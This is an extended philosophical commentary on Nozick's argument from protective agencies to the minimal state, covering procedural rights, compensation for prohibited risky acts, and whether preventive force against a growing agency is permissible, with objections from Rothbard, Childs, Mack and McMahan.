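| A more cautious person | 3% | Banned | Banned |

The more cautious person has the same right as the agency to resist methods he conscientiously finds unreliable. Nozick's principle about knowledge even seems to support him, because if a method with a 2 percent error rate is feasible, the agency is not judging from the best feasible position. But if he resists the agency's verdict, the agency will punish him, and he cannot punish the agency.

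Everyone in the table could be honest and reasonable. Nozick says that a sensible person would choose the method that minimises the total harm he can expect from wrongful punishment and crime (p. 97). Suppose that 100 innocent people in a population of 10,000 face accusations each year, and that the independent's harsher method would deter more crime if everyone used it.

| Method everyone uses | Innocent people punished | Victims of crime | Total harmed |
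|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's | 5 | 300 | 305 |
| The independent's | 20 | 280 | 300 |

Someone who thinks being punished while innocent is as bad as being a victim of crime will prefer the independent's method, but anyone who thinks it is twice as bad will prefer the agency's, since the totals become 310 for the agency and 320 for the independent. The two methods are equal when wrongful punishment is one and a third times as bad. Nozick doubts that the law of nature determines how to weigh these harms, and he expects people of good will to disagree (p. 97).

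That admission is a problem for his later claim that the agency asserts only a right to act correctly. If the law of nature sets no exact limit, the agency has no correct limit to apply. When it bans a method with an error rate of 20 percent, it is choosing a limit and enforcing it on people who had equally good reasons to choose another.

The error rates are also uncertain. Measuring them requires knowing which of the accused were innocent, which itself requires a method of determining guilt. Even if every past verdict could be checked, an independent who rarely punishes anyone would have too short a record to judge. If his true error rate is 8 percent, which is under the agency's limit, he still has about a 19 percent chance of convicting at least two of the first ten innocent people he accuses, which would give him a recorded error rate of 20 percent or more. Nozick adds that an agency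 will tend to judge other people's methods unreliable, even when they are the same as its own (p. 108). Rothbard, following Childs, goes further and says that nobody can measure such risks at all, because only events like lotteries are uniform and repeated often enough.

Nozick's best defence is that some methods of judging guilt are clearly worse than others. Nobody needs exact error rates to know that reading tea leaves is less reliable than a trial with witnesses. An agency that banned only methods as bad as that, and tolerated any method about as reliable as its own, could plausibly claim to have violated nobody's rights. A history in which every independent reads tea leaves would be enough to answer the anarchist. The agency would keep its monopoly because it would still decide which methods to tolerate, much as a modern state allows private arbitration but can refuse to enforce a ruling.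 An agency that banned every method with an error rate above 10 percent would have a weaker defence.

### The risks of the agency itself

Rothbard asks why independents may not ban the agency's risky activities in turn. Nozick agrees that they may if those activities really are unreliable, but they do not have the strength to do it. Childs asks what would check the agency once it had a monopoly. He argues that careful trials are expensive, so without competition the agency will become less careful, and nobody else will be able to judge its procedures. In the illustration, its error rate could rise from 5 to 12 percent, in which case it would fail its own test and no one could make it stop.

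Nozick says that other agencies can still enter the market and try to replace the dominant one (p. 109), but that the dominant agency has a large advantage because only it can promise customers that nobody will use a method on them that it has not approved. A client who thinks the agency has become careless therefore has to compare its verdicts with those of a smaller rival that cannot protect him from it. The threat of losing customers restrains a careless agency, but less so as the agency grows.

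Nozick's argument about methods also does not explain why the agency could ban a rival that copied its procedures exactly. Childs imagines such a rival and points out that nobody could call it riskier than the state it copied. To justify banning it, Nozick would need a further argument, based on the rival's power.

### Preventive detention

Rothbard's main objection in Mises Daily is that once people may use force against mere risk, nothing limits its use. He asks why a state should not lock up every teenager in a group with a high crime rate until he is old enough to be less dangerous, and "compensate" him with good food and training in a trade. It could also ban alcohol, since drinkers commit more crimes, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Rothbard proposes a strict rule that nobody may use force except against a person directly engaged in an overt act of aggression.

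Nozick requires compensation for people who lose out when others forbid them something merely because it is risky. That would make detention expensive, and a society might decide it could not afford it. But a rich society could pay, so compensation alone does not answer Rothbard, who thinks the detention is wrong even if the detainees are compensated.

A more direct reply uses the principle about knowledge. If an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, a person may not do it without having established that the condition holds. An independent would break this rule by whipping a man on the evidence of tea leaves. A teenager sitting at home does not break it, whatever the crime statistics for his group, because he is not using force on anyone, but people who locked him up would, since they have not established that he has done anything to deserve it.

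Rothbard's own rule does not settle what the agency should do about independents. If the client is innocent, whipping him is an overt act of aggression and the agency may stop it. If he is guilty, whipping him is legitimate punishment and stopping it is the aggression. The agency has to act before it can find out which is true. Any theory that allows private punishment needs some rule for people in this position, and letting them demand evidence before the punishment goes ahead is hardly a step toward totalitarianism.

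Rothbard also denies that procedural rights exist. He says a genuine right requires other people only to refrain from interfering, whereas a right to the least dangerous method of trial requires skilled people to supply one. But Nozick does not endorse that right and mentions it only as something that "might be said" (p. 96). He relies on the claim that nobody may punish a person by an unreliable method, and others can respect that claim by leaving the person alone.

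The reply about preventive detention creates a problem for Nozick. In his chapter on risk, he allows people to forbid risky acts that use no force on anyone, such as driving by a person with epilepsy (pp. 78–79), and Rothbard's objection to this broader claim remains serious. Nozick could drop that claim and still say that an agency may stop an independent who punishes without adequate evidence. But if the independent had no right to punish that way, it is harder to see why the agency should owe him anything for stopping him.

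## Compensation and the step to a minimal state

Nozick explains the debt by comparing independents with drivers who have epilepsy (pp. 78–79). Other people may want to forbid them to drive because a seizure at the wheel could kill someone. But some of them would never cause an accident, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Nozick asks why a driver who would have been harmless should "bear the full burden of our inability" to identify him. If forbidden to drive in a society that depends on cars, he would have to pay for taxis or a chauffeur so that everyone else could be safer. Nozick concludes that the people who become safer should compensate him.

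Independents are in a similar position. Nozick grants that, procedural rights aside, they might have gone on enforcing their rights without violating anyone else's (p. 110), and the agency stops them to benefit its clients.

### What counts as a disadvantage

Nozick thinks that only some bans on risky acts require compensation. If I stop a man from playing Russian roulette on me, I owe him nothing, and people who live near a factory need not pay its owner for giving up a dangerous process (p. 79). Nozick first tries to limit compensation to bans on things that almost everyone does, such as driving. But almost any act is a version of something ordinary. Russian roulette is a more dangerous way of having fun, and the factory's process is a more dangerous way of earning a living (p. 82).

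He therefore counts a ban as disadvantaging someone if it leaves him badly off compared with the normal situation, not merely worse off than he would have been without it. Suppose a manufacturer could earn $100,000 a year with the dangerous process and $80,000 with a safe one. A ban costs him $20,000 a year but does not disadvantage him, because he still earns a good living, like other people who never had a dangerous option. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn anything, the ban would disadvantage him.

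The principle of compensation requires people who ban acts that might harm them to compensate anyone the ban disadvantages (pp. 82–83). They owe compensation only for the disadvantage, which is less than full compensation. Full compensation would leave a person as well off as if nobody had interfered with him (p. 87).

Nozick thinks the principle also prevents bans that are not worth their cost (p. 83). Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $10 to keep drivers with epilepsy off the road, and each such driver would need $4,000 for taxis. The 1,000 people can afford to compensate two drivers, for $8,000, but not three, for $12,000. With three drivers the ban therefore does not happen, which Nozick thinks is the right result. The example assumes that someone can collect $10 from everyone who benefits, which a protective agency can do through its fees.

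The principle depends on knowing what the normal situation is, but Nozick has no theory of it. He refers to a theory of disadvantage "if one had it" (p. 82), and admits that he is not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he has not worked out (p. 87).

### Why the agency need not bargain

Nozick considers the objection that the agency either has a right to stop the independents and owes them nothing, or has no such right and should leave them alone (p. 83). He calls this dilemma "too short", because a person may have a right to forbid something only if he compensates those he forbids.

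Even so, the agency could offer to buy the independents' agreement. An independent whom the ban disadvantages by $180 might hold out for $900 if the clients would pay that much to be safe from him. Nozick normally wants people to negotiate before they cross a boundary, so he needs to explain why the independent may not hold out for the higher price.

His reason is that some exchanges are unproductive (pp. 84–86). Buying bread leaves me better off than if the baker had nothing to do with me, but paying someone not to harm me gets me only what I would have had if he had never existed. Nozick's second test is whether the seller has any reason to do the thing apart from being paid not to do it. Paying a neighbour not to put up an ugly building on his land is productive if he really wants to build it, but not if he invented the plan only to get my money.

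Blackmail is Nozick's main example. The victim would be no worse off if the blackmailer did not exist, so the blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet. If an author finds a secret that would raise his book's royalties from $45,000 to $50,000, he may charge the person concerned no more than $5,000 to leave it out, even if that person would pay $30,000.

Like the author in Nozick's example who has his own reason to publish someone's secret, independents have their own reason to punish people who rob them. But when an independent stops punishing people himself, a client gains only a smaller risk of wrongful punishment. Nozick concludes that the agency owes the independent compensation for his disadvantage but no share of the clients' gain (p. 86).

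Rothbard, in Mises Daily, calls this the "drop dead" principle, because it makes an exchange suspect if one party would be better off with the other dead. He points out that two people bidding for the same painting would each be better off if the other died, and asks whether the law should therefore ban both from the auction. The objection misses Nozick's point, since the bidders are not selling each other anything. Nozick also says the test gives only a necessary condition for an activity to be unproductive (p. 84).

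Rothbard credits Gordon with an objection that is harder to answer. People who preferred other protectors would be better off if the dominant agency did not exist, so by Nozick's test they seem entitled to prohibit it. The agency stops independents from protecting themselves and then sells them protection against its own clients, which looks uncomfortably like the protection rackets that Nozick condemns on p. 86. Nozick's second test helps distinguish the two. A racketeer threatens people in order to sell them safety, whereas the agency imposes its ban to keep its clients safe and would have that reason even if it sold the independents nothing.

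Nozick's argument also has a gap that he notes only in passing. He says the comparison "wouldn't do if I deserved to be harmed by you" (p. 84). A guilty client does deserve punishment, and the independent withholds it when the agency protects the client. The argument that independents may not bargain therefore works only for innocent clients, and the agency does not yet know which clients those are.

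### How the agency pays

Because the ban stops an independent from punishing the agency's clients, he cannot deter them from harming him. Nozick expects the agency to compensate him by protecting him against its clients, because that should cost less than leaving him unprotected and paying for his losses afterwards (pp. 110–111). Otherwise, he reasons, people would save their money and insure themselves against losses instead of buying protection.

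The agency need not pay the full price of an independent's policy. A person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive saves the cost of a car, so those who forbid him owe him only the part of his taxi fares that this saving does not cover (p. 111). Likewise, an independent saves what he used to spend on protecting himself. If a basic policy costs $300 a year and protecting himself cost him $120, the agency owes him $180.

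That figure assumes that the $120 was in cash and that he cannot afford to pay more. If protecting himself took only time and effort, he has no money to put toward a policy, and Nozick says the agency may not leave a poor person to choose between going unprotected and taking paid work to earn the premium (p. 112). But the agency may expect people to pay whatever they can without being disadvantaged. The table applies these rules to the $300 policy.

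| Money he used to spend protecting himself | Further money he can spare | He pays | The agency pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | None | $120 | $180 |
| $120 | $50 | $170 | $130 |
| None, only time and effort | None | $0 | $300 |
| $120 | $180 or more | $300 | $0 |

The agency can give the independent cash or a cheaper policy. Nozick discusses cash on pp. 111–112, though Rothbard complains that he never considers it. The choice makes little difference in practice, because the dominant agency is the only effective supplier of protection and the independent would almost always have to return the cash to it as part-payment for a policy.

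This protection covers independents against the agency's clients but not against one another. A well-off independent gets no subsidy, and one who refuses to pay his share gets no protection (pp. 112–113). For these independents, the state's protection amounts to an opportunity to buy a policy. The agency therefore only loosely meets Nozick's second condition for a state, that it protect everyone in its territory.

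### Whether the subsidy is redistribution

The clients pay for the subsidy through higher prices. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 people in a territory are independents and that each is owed $180. The total is $90,000, which adds about $9 a year to what each of the 9,500 clients pays. An anarchist would say that the agency is making some people pay for the protection of others.

Nozick replies that whether a payment is redistributive depends on the reason for it (p. 114). The clients want a ban that makes other people worse off, and they owe the subsidy as compensation. He imagines an agency that sells two policies, only one of which protects the holder against risky private punishment. Only people who buy that one have to help pay for the independents, because buyers of the cheaper policy give up the benefit of the ban. Nozick still expects almost everyone to want the fuller protection.

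This is a good answer to the charge of redistribution if the principle of compensation is sound. The same reasoning can justify other apparent redistribution. If people may forbid dangerous acts by those without liability insurance, those imposing the ban would have to compensate the poor for it, and the poor could use the money to buy the insurance. Nozick used an exclamation point to mark his surprise at this result (p. 115).

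The subsidy may also tempt clients to leave the agency and claim it. Nozick thinks few would, because it is available only to people whom the full price would disadvantage, and because the subsidized protection does not cover disputes with other independents (p. 113). Warren doubts this and says Nozick gives people a reason to hold out for a lower rate. In the illustration, a poor client who leaves pays $120 instead of $300. If 95 percent of people are clients, he loses protection in only one dispute in twenty. So the limits on protection would deter few poor clients from leaving, and Nozick has to rely mostly on few people qualifying.

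In a passage that Rothbard quotes in Mises Daily, Childs argued that paying compensation raises the agency's price, which leads more people to prefer other protectors. They then need compensation too, which raises the price again, until only a few wealthy enthusiasts are still paying. Whether this happens depends on how many more people each price increase entitles to compensation. In the illustration, if every extra dollar adds 10 people, the price settles at about $312. If every extra dollar adds 35, no price covers the cost and the agency collapses as Childs predicted. The lower rate seems more likely, since people who leave merely because they dislike the higher price are not entitled to compensation.

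### Rights that others may cross for a price

Warren's larger objection is that the principle abandons the idea of rights as side constraints. He accepts that people may sometimes cross a boundary without consent. A doctor on a plane may treat an unconscious passenger, for example, because the passenger cannot be asked and would surely agree. But the independent is conscious and refuses, and no catastrophe is about to happen. Warren rejects the criticism that Nozick would allow any violation as long as the violator pays afterwards, since Nozick applies the principle only to certain risky acts. He still thinks that by requiring compensation, Nozick tacitly admits that the agency has done something morally questionable.

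Mack's diagnosis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the distinction between property rules, which require consent, and liability rules, which require only compensation. In the opening chapters, Nozick writes as though property rules protected people's rights. In Chapter 4, according to Mack, Nozick presumes that rights have only the protection of a liability rule, unless nothing could compensate the victim, the act would spread fear, or there are gains to divide.

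On this reading, the step to the state works because Nozick thinks none of these exceptions applies to independents. The agency can compensate them, its ban (he seems to assume) does not frighten them, and the exchange is unproductive, so there are no gains to divide. The agency may therefore override their claim to enforce their own rights and compensate them for it.

In Chapter 7, Nozick goes back to requiring consent. He says that someone with a property right in a thing has the right to decide what happens to it (p. 171). He objects to taking the fruits of a person's labour because it takes that person's time without his consent, and he does not suggest that compensation would make this acceptable. Under this view, the agency could not stop independents without their agreement. Applying the Chapter 4 view to wages would weaken his case against taxation.

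Mack argues that, under a liability rule, my right to my money is a right to compensation if someone takes it. A state could therefore tax me without my consent as long as it gave me protection worth at least as much to me as the tax. Nozick prefers negotiation where it is possible, but many people would refuse to pay for protection because they expect to benefit from the safer streets their neighbours pay for. Negotiation would therefore fail, and the state could tax people directly, provided the tax itself did not frighten them.

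Suppose the tax is $300. Someone who values the protection at $350 has no complaint, while someone who values it at $200 is owed another $100. This argument for a minimal state is much shorter than Nozick's, but it could also justify taxing people for roads or schools if each taxpayer got enough in return. Nozick could not accept that, because he argues in Part II of his book that no state larger than the minimal one is justified.

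Nozick gives some reason to reject Mack's reading. He says we should not think of his case merely as one in which the agency crosses a border that protects the independent's risky act (pp. 86–87). Someone who crosses a border must restore the victim to his earlier position, while the agency need only make up for the disadvantage it imposes on the independent. On Nozick's account, the independent has no right to use a dangerous method, and the agency may stop him only if it compensates him. This would keep the principle from justifying taxation, since keeping one's wages is not a risky act.

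But it leaves Nozick with a duty that he has not explained. He and the anarchist agree that people normally owe one another help only if they have promised it or have wronged someone. The clients have made no promise to the independents and, on this account, have not wronged them. The best support for the duty is that a person who might have been harmless should not bear the whole burden of other people's uncertainty. That seems fair, but an anarchist can agree and still deny that this fairness entitles anyone to use force.

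### People who refuse the compensation

In Mises Daily, Rothbard argues that nobody can know how much compensation would be enough. Someone who buys a newspaper for 15 cents shows only that he preferred the paper to the money at that moment. An owner may value a painting above its market price, and if asked how much, he has a reason to exaggerate. Rothbard concludes that the existence of a single fervent anarchist would defeat Nozick's argument, because no payment could compensate the anarchist for his horror at seeing a state emerge.

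This would be a strong objection if the agency owed full compensation, but it owes compensation only for disadvantage, which does not include grief at the agency's existence. It mainly needs to know the price of a basic policy and what an independent used to spend on protecting himself, and it can find out both reasonably well. It would have more trouble finding out how much a person can spare without being disadvantaged, and people would have a reason to understate that amount. Modern governments have the same problem when they decide who qualifies for benefits, and they manage it imperfectly.

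Rothbard's anarchist still has a complaint about the form of the compensation, which is more services from the agency whose power he objects to. Childs, whom Rothbard quotes, wrote sarcastically of Nozick's generosity, "He will give us nothing less than the State." Childs was wrong to add that people cannot refuse, since Nozick lets an independent decline the policy, but refusing does not restore the independent's right to use his own method. As Warren says, Nozick has to hold that the agency has not violated a person's rights even if that person thinks the offer unjust and turns it down.

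Nozick could tell a history in which every independent is poor or stubborn and gladly takes the cheap policy. None of them agreed to the ban in advance, so the state would still lack universal consent. But this history would leave out the principled anarchist, whose objection Nozick set out to answer.

### Childs's route back to anarchy

Childs also tried to turn Nozick's method against him by describing a series of steps from the minimal state back to anarchy. Rothbard reproduces the argument in Mises Daily:

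1. A new agency copies the minimal state's procedures and lets it watch its trials, so the state cannot ban it as too risky.
2. The new agency charges less, because it does not pay compensation or the cost of supervising anyone.
3. The state loses customers and stops paying compensation to save money, which makes it an ultraminimal state again. The people it used to compensate join the new agency.
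4. Other agencies follow. Their records are good, so the state stops watching them and makes cheaper agreements with them instead. It is now merely a dominant agency.
5. It has grown inefficient without competition and ends up as one agency among many.

In the illustration, compensation gives the new agency a price advantage of about $9. In the earlier example of disputes between agencies, clients of an agency with 5 percent of the market lose about $9 a year by belonging to the smaller agency if the two agencies share a court, and $180 if they don't. So the new agency could compete only if the dominant agency cooperated with it. The price advantage and the loss would then be about equal, and the saving on supervision might decide which agency clients chose.

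Nozick has a good reply to the second step. Only those who impose the ban and benefit from it must pay compensation (p. 110). If the new agency also protects its clients against independents with unreliable methods, it owes compensation too and loses most of its price advantage. If it does not, it sells the cheaper, less complete policy that Nozick expects few people to want.

The third step is also a problem for Childs's claim that every step is morally permissible, because under Nozick's principle the state may not stop paying compensation while it keeps the ban. It could drop both, but its clients would then again face punishment based on tea-leaf readings, and many of them would look for an agency that still offered protection against it.

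The first step is the strongest. If every agency had reliable procedures, none could object to the others as too risky, and the territory would have several protectors, probably with a common court. Childs would call this arrangement anarchy, while Nozick would probably call it a federation.

### The missing incentive to pay

Nozick admits that the people who run an ultraminimal state might not pay compensation (p. 119). His account relies on them to do what they morally should, and he says an explanation that also gave them an incentive would inspire more confidence. He still thinks his account is an invisible-hand explanation, because the people paying compensation are only trying to settle particular debts.

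The agency in the illustration has an incentive to stop paying compensation, which would save it $90,000 a year and let it cut each client's price by $9. The people it would cheat are a small minority who could complain only to the agency itself.

Nozick could point to some opposing incentives. Clients might leave an agency that treated independents badly, and independents with nothing to lose might turn to violence. These incentives are weakest when the independents are few and poor, and many clients might care more about saving $9 than about how strangers are treated.

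The philosopher R. L. Holmes raised a related problem in 1977, which Rothbard summarises in a note in Mises Daily. Nozick says that people can reach the ultraminimal state without doing anything wrong, but that those who run it are morally obliged to go on to the minimal state. Holmes argued that if staying there would be wrong, the ultraminimal state was not morally acceptable in the first place. Nozick can avoid the contradiction by making the ban and the compensation start together. But then the ultraminimal state is permissible only while its operators are arranging to pay, and an agency that imposes the ban without paying compensation has no right to its monopoly.

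## Whether anyone may stop an agency from becoming dominant

Nozick's dominant agency gains its monopoly through a right of self-defence that everyone has. In chapter 6 he asks whether this right would also let people stop an agency from becoming dominant (pp. 120–121). When most people in a territory join one agency, they become safer, but everyone else becomes less able to resist injustices by the clients or the agency. If people may forbid unreliable methods of punishment because they are dangerous, perhaps they may also forbid others from gaining such power.

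If people could forbid whatever might endanger them, a dominant agency could use force to keep its position. A growing rival might overtake it, or several small agencies might unite against it, so it could forbid people to join its rivals, forbid its own clients to leave, and limit how much power anyone else acquired. People who feared the agency could use the same argument while it was still small and forbid their neighbours to join it, so that no state could arise. Nozick therefore needs a right that lets people forbid unreliable procedures, such as a trial by tea leaves, without letting them forbid others to choose a protector.

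Locke thought that any group could form a political community without asking outsiders, because outsiders kept all the freedom they had before (sect. 95). Nozick replies in an endnote that outsiders lose security even though they keep their rights, because they can no longer defend those rights effectively (p. 341). Locke makes a similar point when he says a man is much worse off facing the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 others than that of 100,000 separate people (sect. 137).

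### Why both people join

Nozick imagines two people with four options each (p. 122). Each can join an agency or stay out, and either way he can let the other join one or try to forbid it. The first number in each cell of the table is the first person's payoff, and *x* is each person's payoff if neither joins.

| First person | Second joins, allows | Second joins, forbids | Second stays out, allows | Second stays out, forbids |
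|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joins, allows** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| **Joins, forbids** | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| **Stays out, allows** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* | *x*, *x* |
| **Stays out, forbids** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* | *x*, *x* |

The numbers are based on the assumptions that it is better to be a client of the dominant agency than not, and better still if the other person is not a client. Nozick warns against taking the exact intervals between them too seriously (p. 123).

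Someone who joins does at least as well by forbidding as by allowing. He gets 6 instead of 5 if the other person joins and allows, 5 instead of 4 if the other person joins and forbids, and 10 either way if the other person stays out. Staying out gives him the same result whether or not he tries to forbid. So he only has to compare staying out with joining and forbidding. If the other person joins, he gets 0 by staying out and at least 5 by joining and forbidding. If the other person stays out, he gets *x* by staying out and 10 by joining and forbidding. As long as *x* is below 10, a person without moral scruples will join and forbid, whatever he expects the other to do. Both people reason this way, so each gets 5.

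Whether they should regret this depends on *x*. If *x* is 3, both are better off than they would have been in the state of nature. If *x* is 7, both would prefer that neither had joined. But each can get 10 instead of 7 by joining while the other stays out, and risks getting 0 if only he stays out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one a cartel faces. Some writers say that a proper function of the state is to rescue people from prisoner's dilemmas by forbidding the tempting choice. Nozick points out that here the state would be the unfortunate outcome of the dilemma (p. 124).

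People cannot easily preserve the anarchy by force either. A lone person who tries to stop others from joining an agency will face people who have already combined, so he needs allies. But a group strong enough to keep everyone from joining an agency is itself a protective association, and other people will combine to defend themselves against it.

The payoffs add up to 10 in every cell where at least one person joins, so forbidding only shifts safety from one person to the other. If *x* is 7, the total is 14 when neither joins. If *x* were 12, joining would no longer be best whatever the other person did, and a person who was more than about 71 percent sure that the other would stay out should stay out too. The 0 for the person left outside assumes that nobody compensates him. An agency that paid what Nozick says it owes would raise the 0, although compensation that covers only disadvantages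 would probably not make staying out as attractive as joining.

### Growing stronger and starting an attack

Unlike Nozick's people, the people in the matrix have no moral constraints. It seems that anyone who joins an agency should let others do the same. One could reply that each person knows his own peaceful intentions better than he knows the other's, so their positions differ. Nozick finds this argument messy and, following the historian Lord Acton, wonders whether people can be sure even of their own intentions (p. 125). He instead looks for something wrong with the act of forbidding others to join, and turns to the ethics of war.

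On the usual view, a country may attack a neighbour that is about to attack it, or that has announced that it will attack as soon as it is ready, but not one that is merely getting stronger and might attack one day (p. 126). Writers on war now generally call force against an imminent attack pre-emptive and force against a more distant threat preventive.

Nozick shows that the greater probability of an imminent attack cannot fully explain why it justifies force. Suppose neutral experts put the chance that a growing neighbour will attack within ten years at 20 percent. Alternatively, suppose the neighbour has built a device that has a 20 percent chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing, and the countdown has begun. The threatened country may demand that its neighbour dismantle the device, and may attack if it refuses. The probability is the same in both cases, but only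 the device justifies force. Nozick would say the same about a spinning roulette wheel with a 2.5 percent chance of bringing the damage of war.

Once the neighbour has started the device, the harm can occur without anyone making another decision. A neighbour that is merely arming, however, will do harm only if its leaders later decide to attack. Greater strength may make that decision more likely, but they have not made it yet.

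### Later decisions to do wrong

Nozick suggests a principle to explain this (p. 127). Some acts are harmless unless the person who does them later makes a major decision to do wrong. Others may forbid such an act only if it is "a planned prelude" to the wrong. The test for whether an act is of this kind is whether it would be harmless if the person could never make such a decision.

Driving with epilepsy fails the test because a seizure can cause harm without the driver deciding to do wrong. An independent who relies on tea leaves also fails, since he can whip an innocent man while meaning to punish only the guilty. A rival agency passes because, however large it grows, it harms nobody unless its managers decide to misuse its strength. The dominant agency may therefore ban an unreliable method of punishment but not a competitor. It may not suppress Childs's rival, which copies its procedures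 exactly, even if that rival is about to overtake it. By the same principle, nobody may stop people from joining the first agency.

Nozick puts the principle forward tentatively, and considers versions that allow people to forbid more or less (p. 128):

- People may forbid wrong decisions, acts that carry them out, and dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision.
- People may forbid only the last wrong decision needed to produce the harm.
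- People may forbid only going past the last clear point at which someone could reverse that decision.

All of these protect people who join or strengthen an agency, so Nozick does not choose among them. He also says that a process can count as already under way even if the person who started it has to reaffirm his decision (p. 127). The principle does not excuse someone who persuades others to do wrong. Nozick denies that each act carries a fixed amount of responsibility, which the person who carries it out uses up (pp. 129–130).

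Another qualification concerns acts that make wrongdoing easier for other people, such as publishing the plans of bank alarm systems (pp. 127–128). Nozick sets these aside because he is interested in agents who might later do wrong themselves. That works if an agency is a single agent. But a client who joins will not decide whether the agency turns to extortion, and the managers who will decide may not work there yet. Joining therefore looks rather like publishing the alarm plans, since it adds to a power that other people may misuse. Nozick could reply that clients join to protect themselves, whereas the clearest candidates for a ban are acts that could have no purpose except to help wrongdoers. This reply is sufficient for clients, but it leaves open how much power a person may build up if he will eventually hand it on to someone else.

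In an endnote (p. 342), Nozick imagines a country that forbids its neighbour to arm, annexes it, and claims that protecting the neighbour's citizens compensates them for the ban. He leaves the reader to explain why this excuse fails. One answer, based on the principle about later decisions, is that compensation can make a ban permissible only when others may forbid the banned act, and they may not forbid arming in self-defence. The same excuse would fail for an agency that crushed its rivals and then gave their clients free protection.

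### The cost of waiting

The principle requires people to stand by while an agency grows, and by the time it does wrong they may be too weak to resist. Nozick raises this objection himself and answers that it is "not absurd" to require them to wait, as long as the early stages involve no commitment to a later wrong and the growing agency has good reasons for what it does (pp. 128–129). This is a modest defence, and the harm from waiting could be very large.

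Hirshleifer's formula for dividing the spoils of a fight gives a rough estimate of how much outsiders lose if they must wait to resist until the agency has grown. Suppose that everyone outside the agency unites against it, that each side's force is proportional to its numbers, and that the decisiveness parameter is 2. When the agency has 60 percent of the population, the outsiders get about 31 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. When it has 95 percent, they get about 0.3 percent, so a right to resist that they can use only at that stage is worth almost nothing.

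Acting at the earlier stage has a drawback too, since it can wrong innocent agencies. If one in twenty agencies that reach 60 percent would later turn on outsiders, attacking all of them at that point would wrong nineteen for every one it stopped.

Outsiders who worry about a growing agency may strengthen their own agencies, form an alliance, or refuse to do business with its clients, and it may not use force to stop them. But they would be working against the incentives that made the agency large. A customer who stays with a weaker agency to keep the balance of power gets worse protection, and his choice makes almost no difference to whether the larger agency becomes dominant.

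### Liability before an attack

Philosophers wrote very little about pre-emptive and preventive war before the Iraq War of 2003, according to Dipert (2006). Since then Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, has examined when someone who has not yet attacked becomes liable to be attacked, meaning that using force against him would not wrong him. He does not discuss Nozick there, but his cases are good tests of the principle.

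McMahan points out that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. An attacker who has already begun may still repent or collapse with a kidney stone. McMahan therefore doubts that the timing of an attack matters in itself. In his Paralysis Case, an illness is about to leave you helpless for a while, and an old enemy plans to kill you in hospital. You have heard him discuss the plan and read the details in his diary, but he has convinced the police that you are delusional, and no other hospital could keep you alive. McMahan thinks you are justified in killing him now if that is the only way to save your life.

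The Paralysis Case counts against Nozick's two stricter versions, since the enemy could still change his mind before the last step. It is not a counterexample to the first version, because the enemy has made a wrong decision and begun to act on it. Nozick saw no need to choose among the versions, but the case is a good reason to prefer the first.

McMahan also thinks that an enemy who had formed the intention to kill you, without planning anything, would be liable. The first version can accept this too, since forming the intention is a wrong decision. But McMahan goes further in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*. Suppose that someone is still considering whether to commit a murder, that this raises the victim's risk of being murdered from almost zero to 10 percent, and that the only chance to intervene is now. McMahan asks why the innocent person should bear that risk instead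 of the person who wrongly created it. This conflicts with all of Nozick's versions, because the potential murderer has not decided anything. McMahan admits that such cases have no practical importance, since nobody can detect an intention that has no outward sign.

McMahan thinks somebody can even become liable without being at fault. In one example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through a freak event, and the car heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to save himself, because she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk of killing someone. He argues that soldiers on their bases in peacetime may be liable for a similar reason if their leaders are secretly planning an unjust war. They chose to join an organisation that expects obedience, and they will probably fight if ordered to.

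An agency's guards are in much the same position as these soldiers. If their managers were secretly planning to rob outsiders, McMahan's argument would make the guards liable before they knew of the plan. But it gives outsiders no claim against guards whose managers are planning nothing wrong. McMahan's *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007) argues that even soldiers who joined the army of a recently aggressive country are not liable if its leaders have decided against further aggression. It also argues that in a long war against an aggressor with universal conscription, the aggressor's high school students are not liable to attack now, even though they will be fighting within a few years. McMahan therefore agrees with Nozick about people who are merely acquiring the ability to do harm, though not about people who are contemplating murder.

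An older view allows more force against agencies that have already done wrong. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that people may forestall a distant threat only by punishing a crime that someone has already begun. On McMahan's reading, once a country has started an unjust war, others may disarm it so that it cannot threaten them later. McMahan's own account requires the offence to be connected with the danger. A violent husband makes himself liable to preventive force if he holds his wife captive, but not if he merely cheats on his taxes.

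The same rule would let outsiders disarm an agency that became dominant by attacking innocent people, at least as far as their safety required. Nozick's principle therefore protects an agency that became dominant through customers' choices much better than one that did so by winning fights.

### Restraining people who have done nothing wrong

The best defence of Nozick's principle is that using force against people merely because they are capable of harm wrongs the innocent. In McMahan's Future Killer Case, doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a combination of genes whose carriers have a more than 99 percent chance of becoming serial killers, even with the best treatment. The boy torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan allows that it may be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, but thinks this would wrong him because he has done nothing to lose his rights.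 He thinks society would owe the boy compensation and should make his life as normal and happy as possible.

The justification in this case is necessity rather than liability, and McMahan holds it to a much higher standard. Intentionally killing people who are not liable must prevent a substantially greater harm, after allowing for the chance that the harm would never have happened. Suppose that breaking up a growing agency would kill 100 people who are not liable, and that the agency has a 5 percent chance of later becoming murderous. If it did, it would have to be expected to kill 2,000 people for the expected deaths to be equal, and far more to justify the attack. McMahan thinks only near-apocalyptic harms would justify full-scale preventive war.

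Nozick discusses similar cases as preventive restraint, which includes curfews, gun control and detention (pp. 142–146). He admits that a ban on private justice is also a preventive measure, and that he does not know whether one can separate it from preventive restraint on grounds of justice. He thinks the principle about later decisions may help. It rules out detaining a person whose crime would depend on a decision he has not made. It might allow others to restrain people who cannot decide otherwise, "mechanisms now set into operation" in Nozick's words, provided that those people receive compensation. He suggests that compensation for detention might mean a guarded area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. He uses this example to show what supporters of preventive detention would have to pay for, not to propose it.

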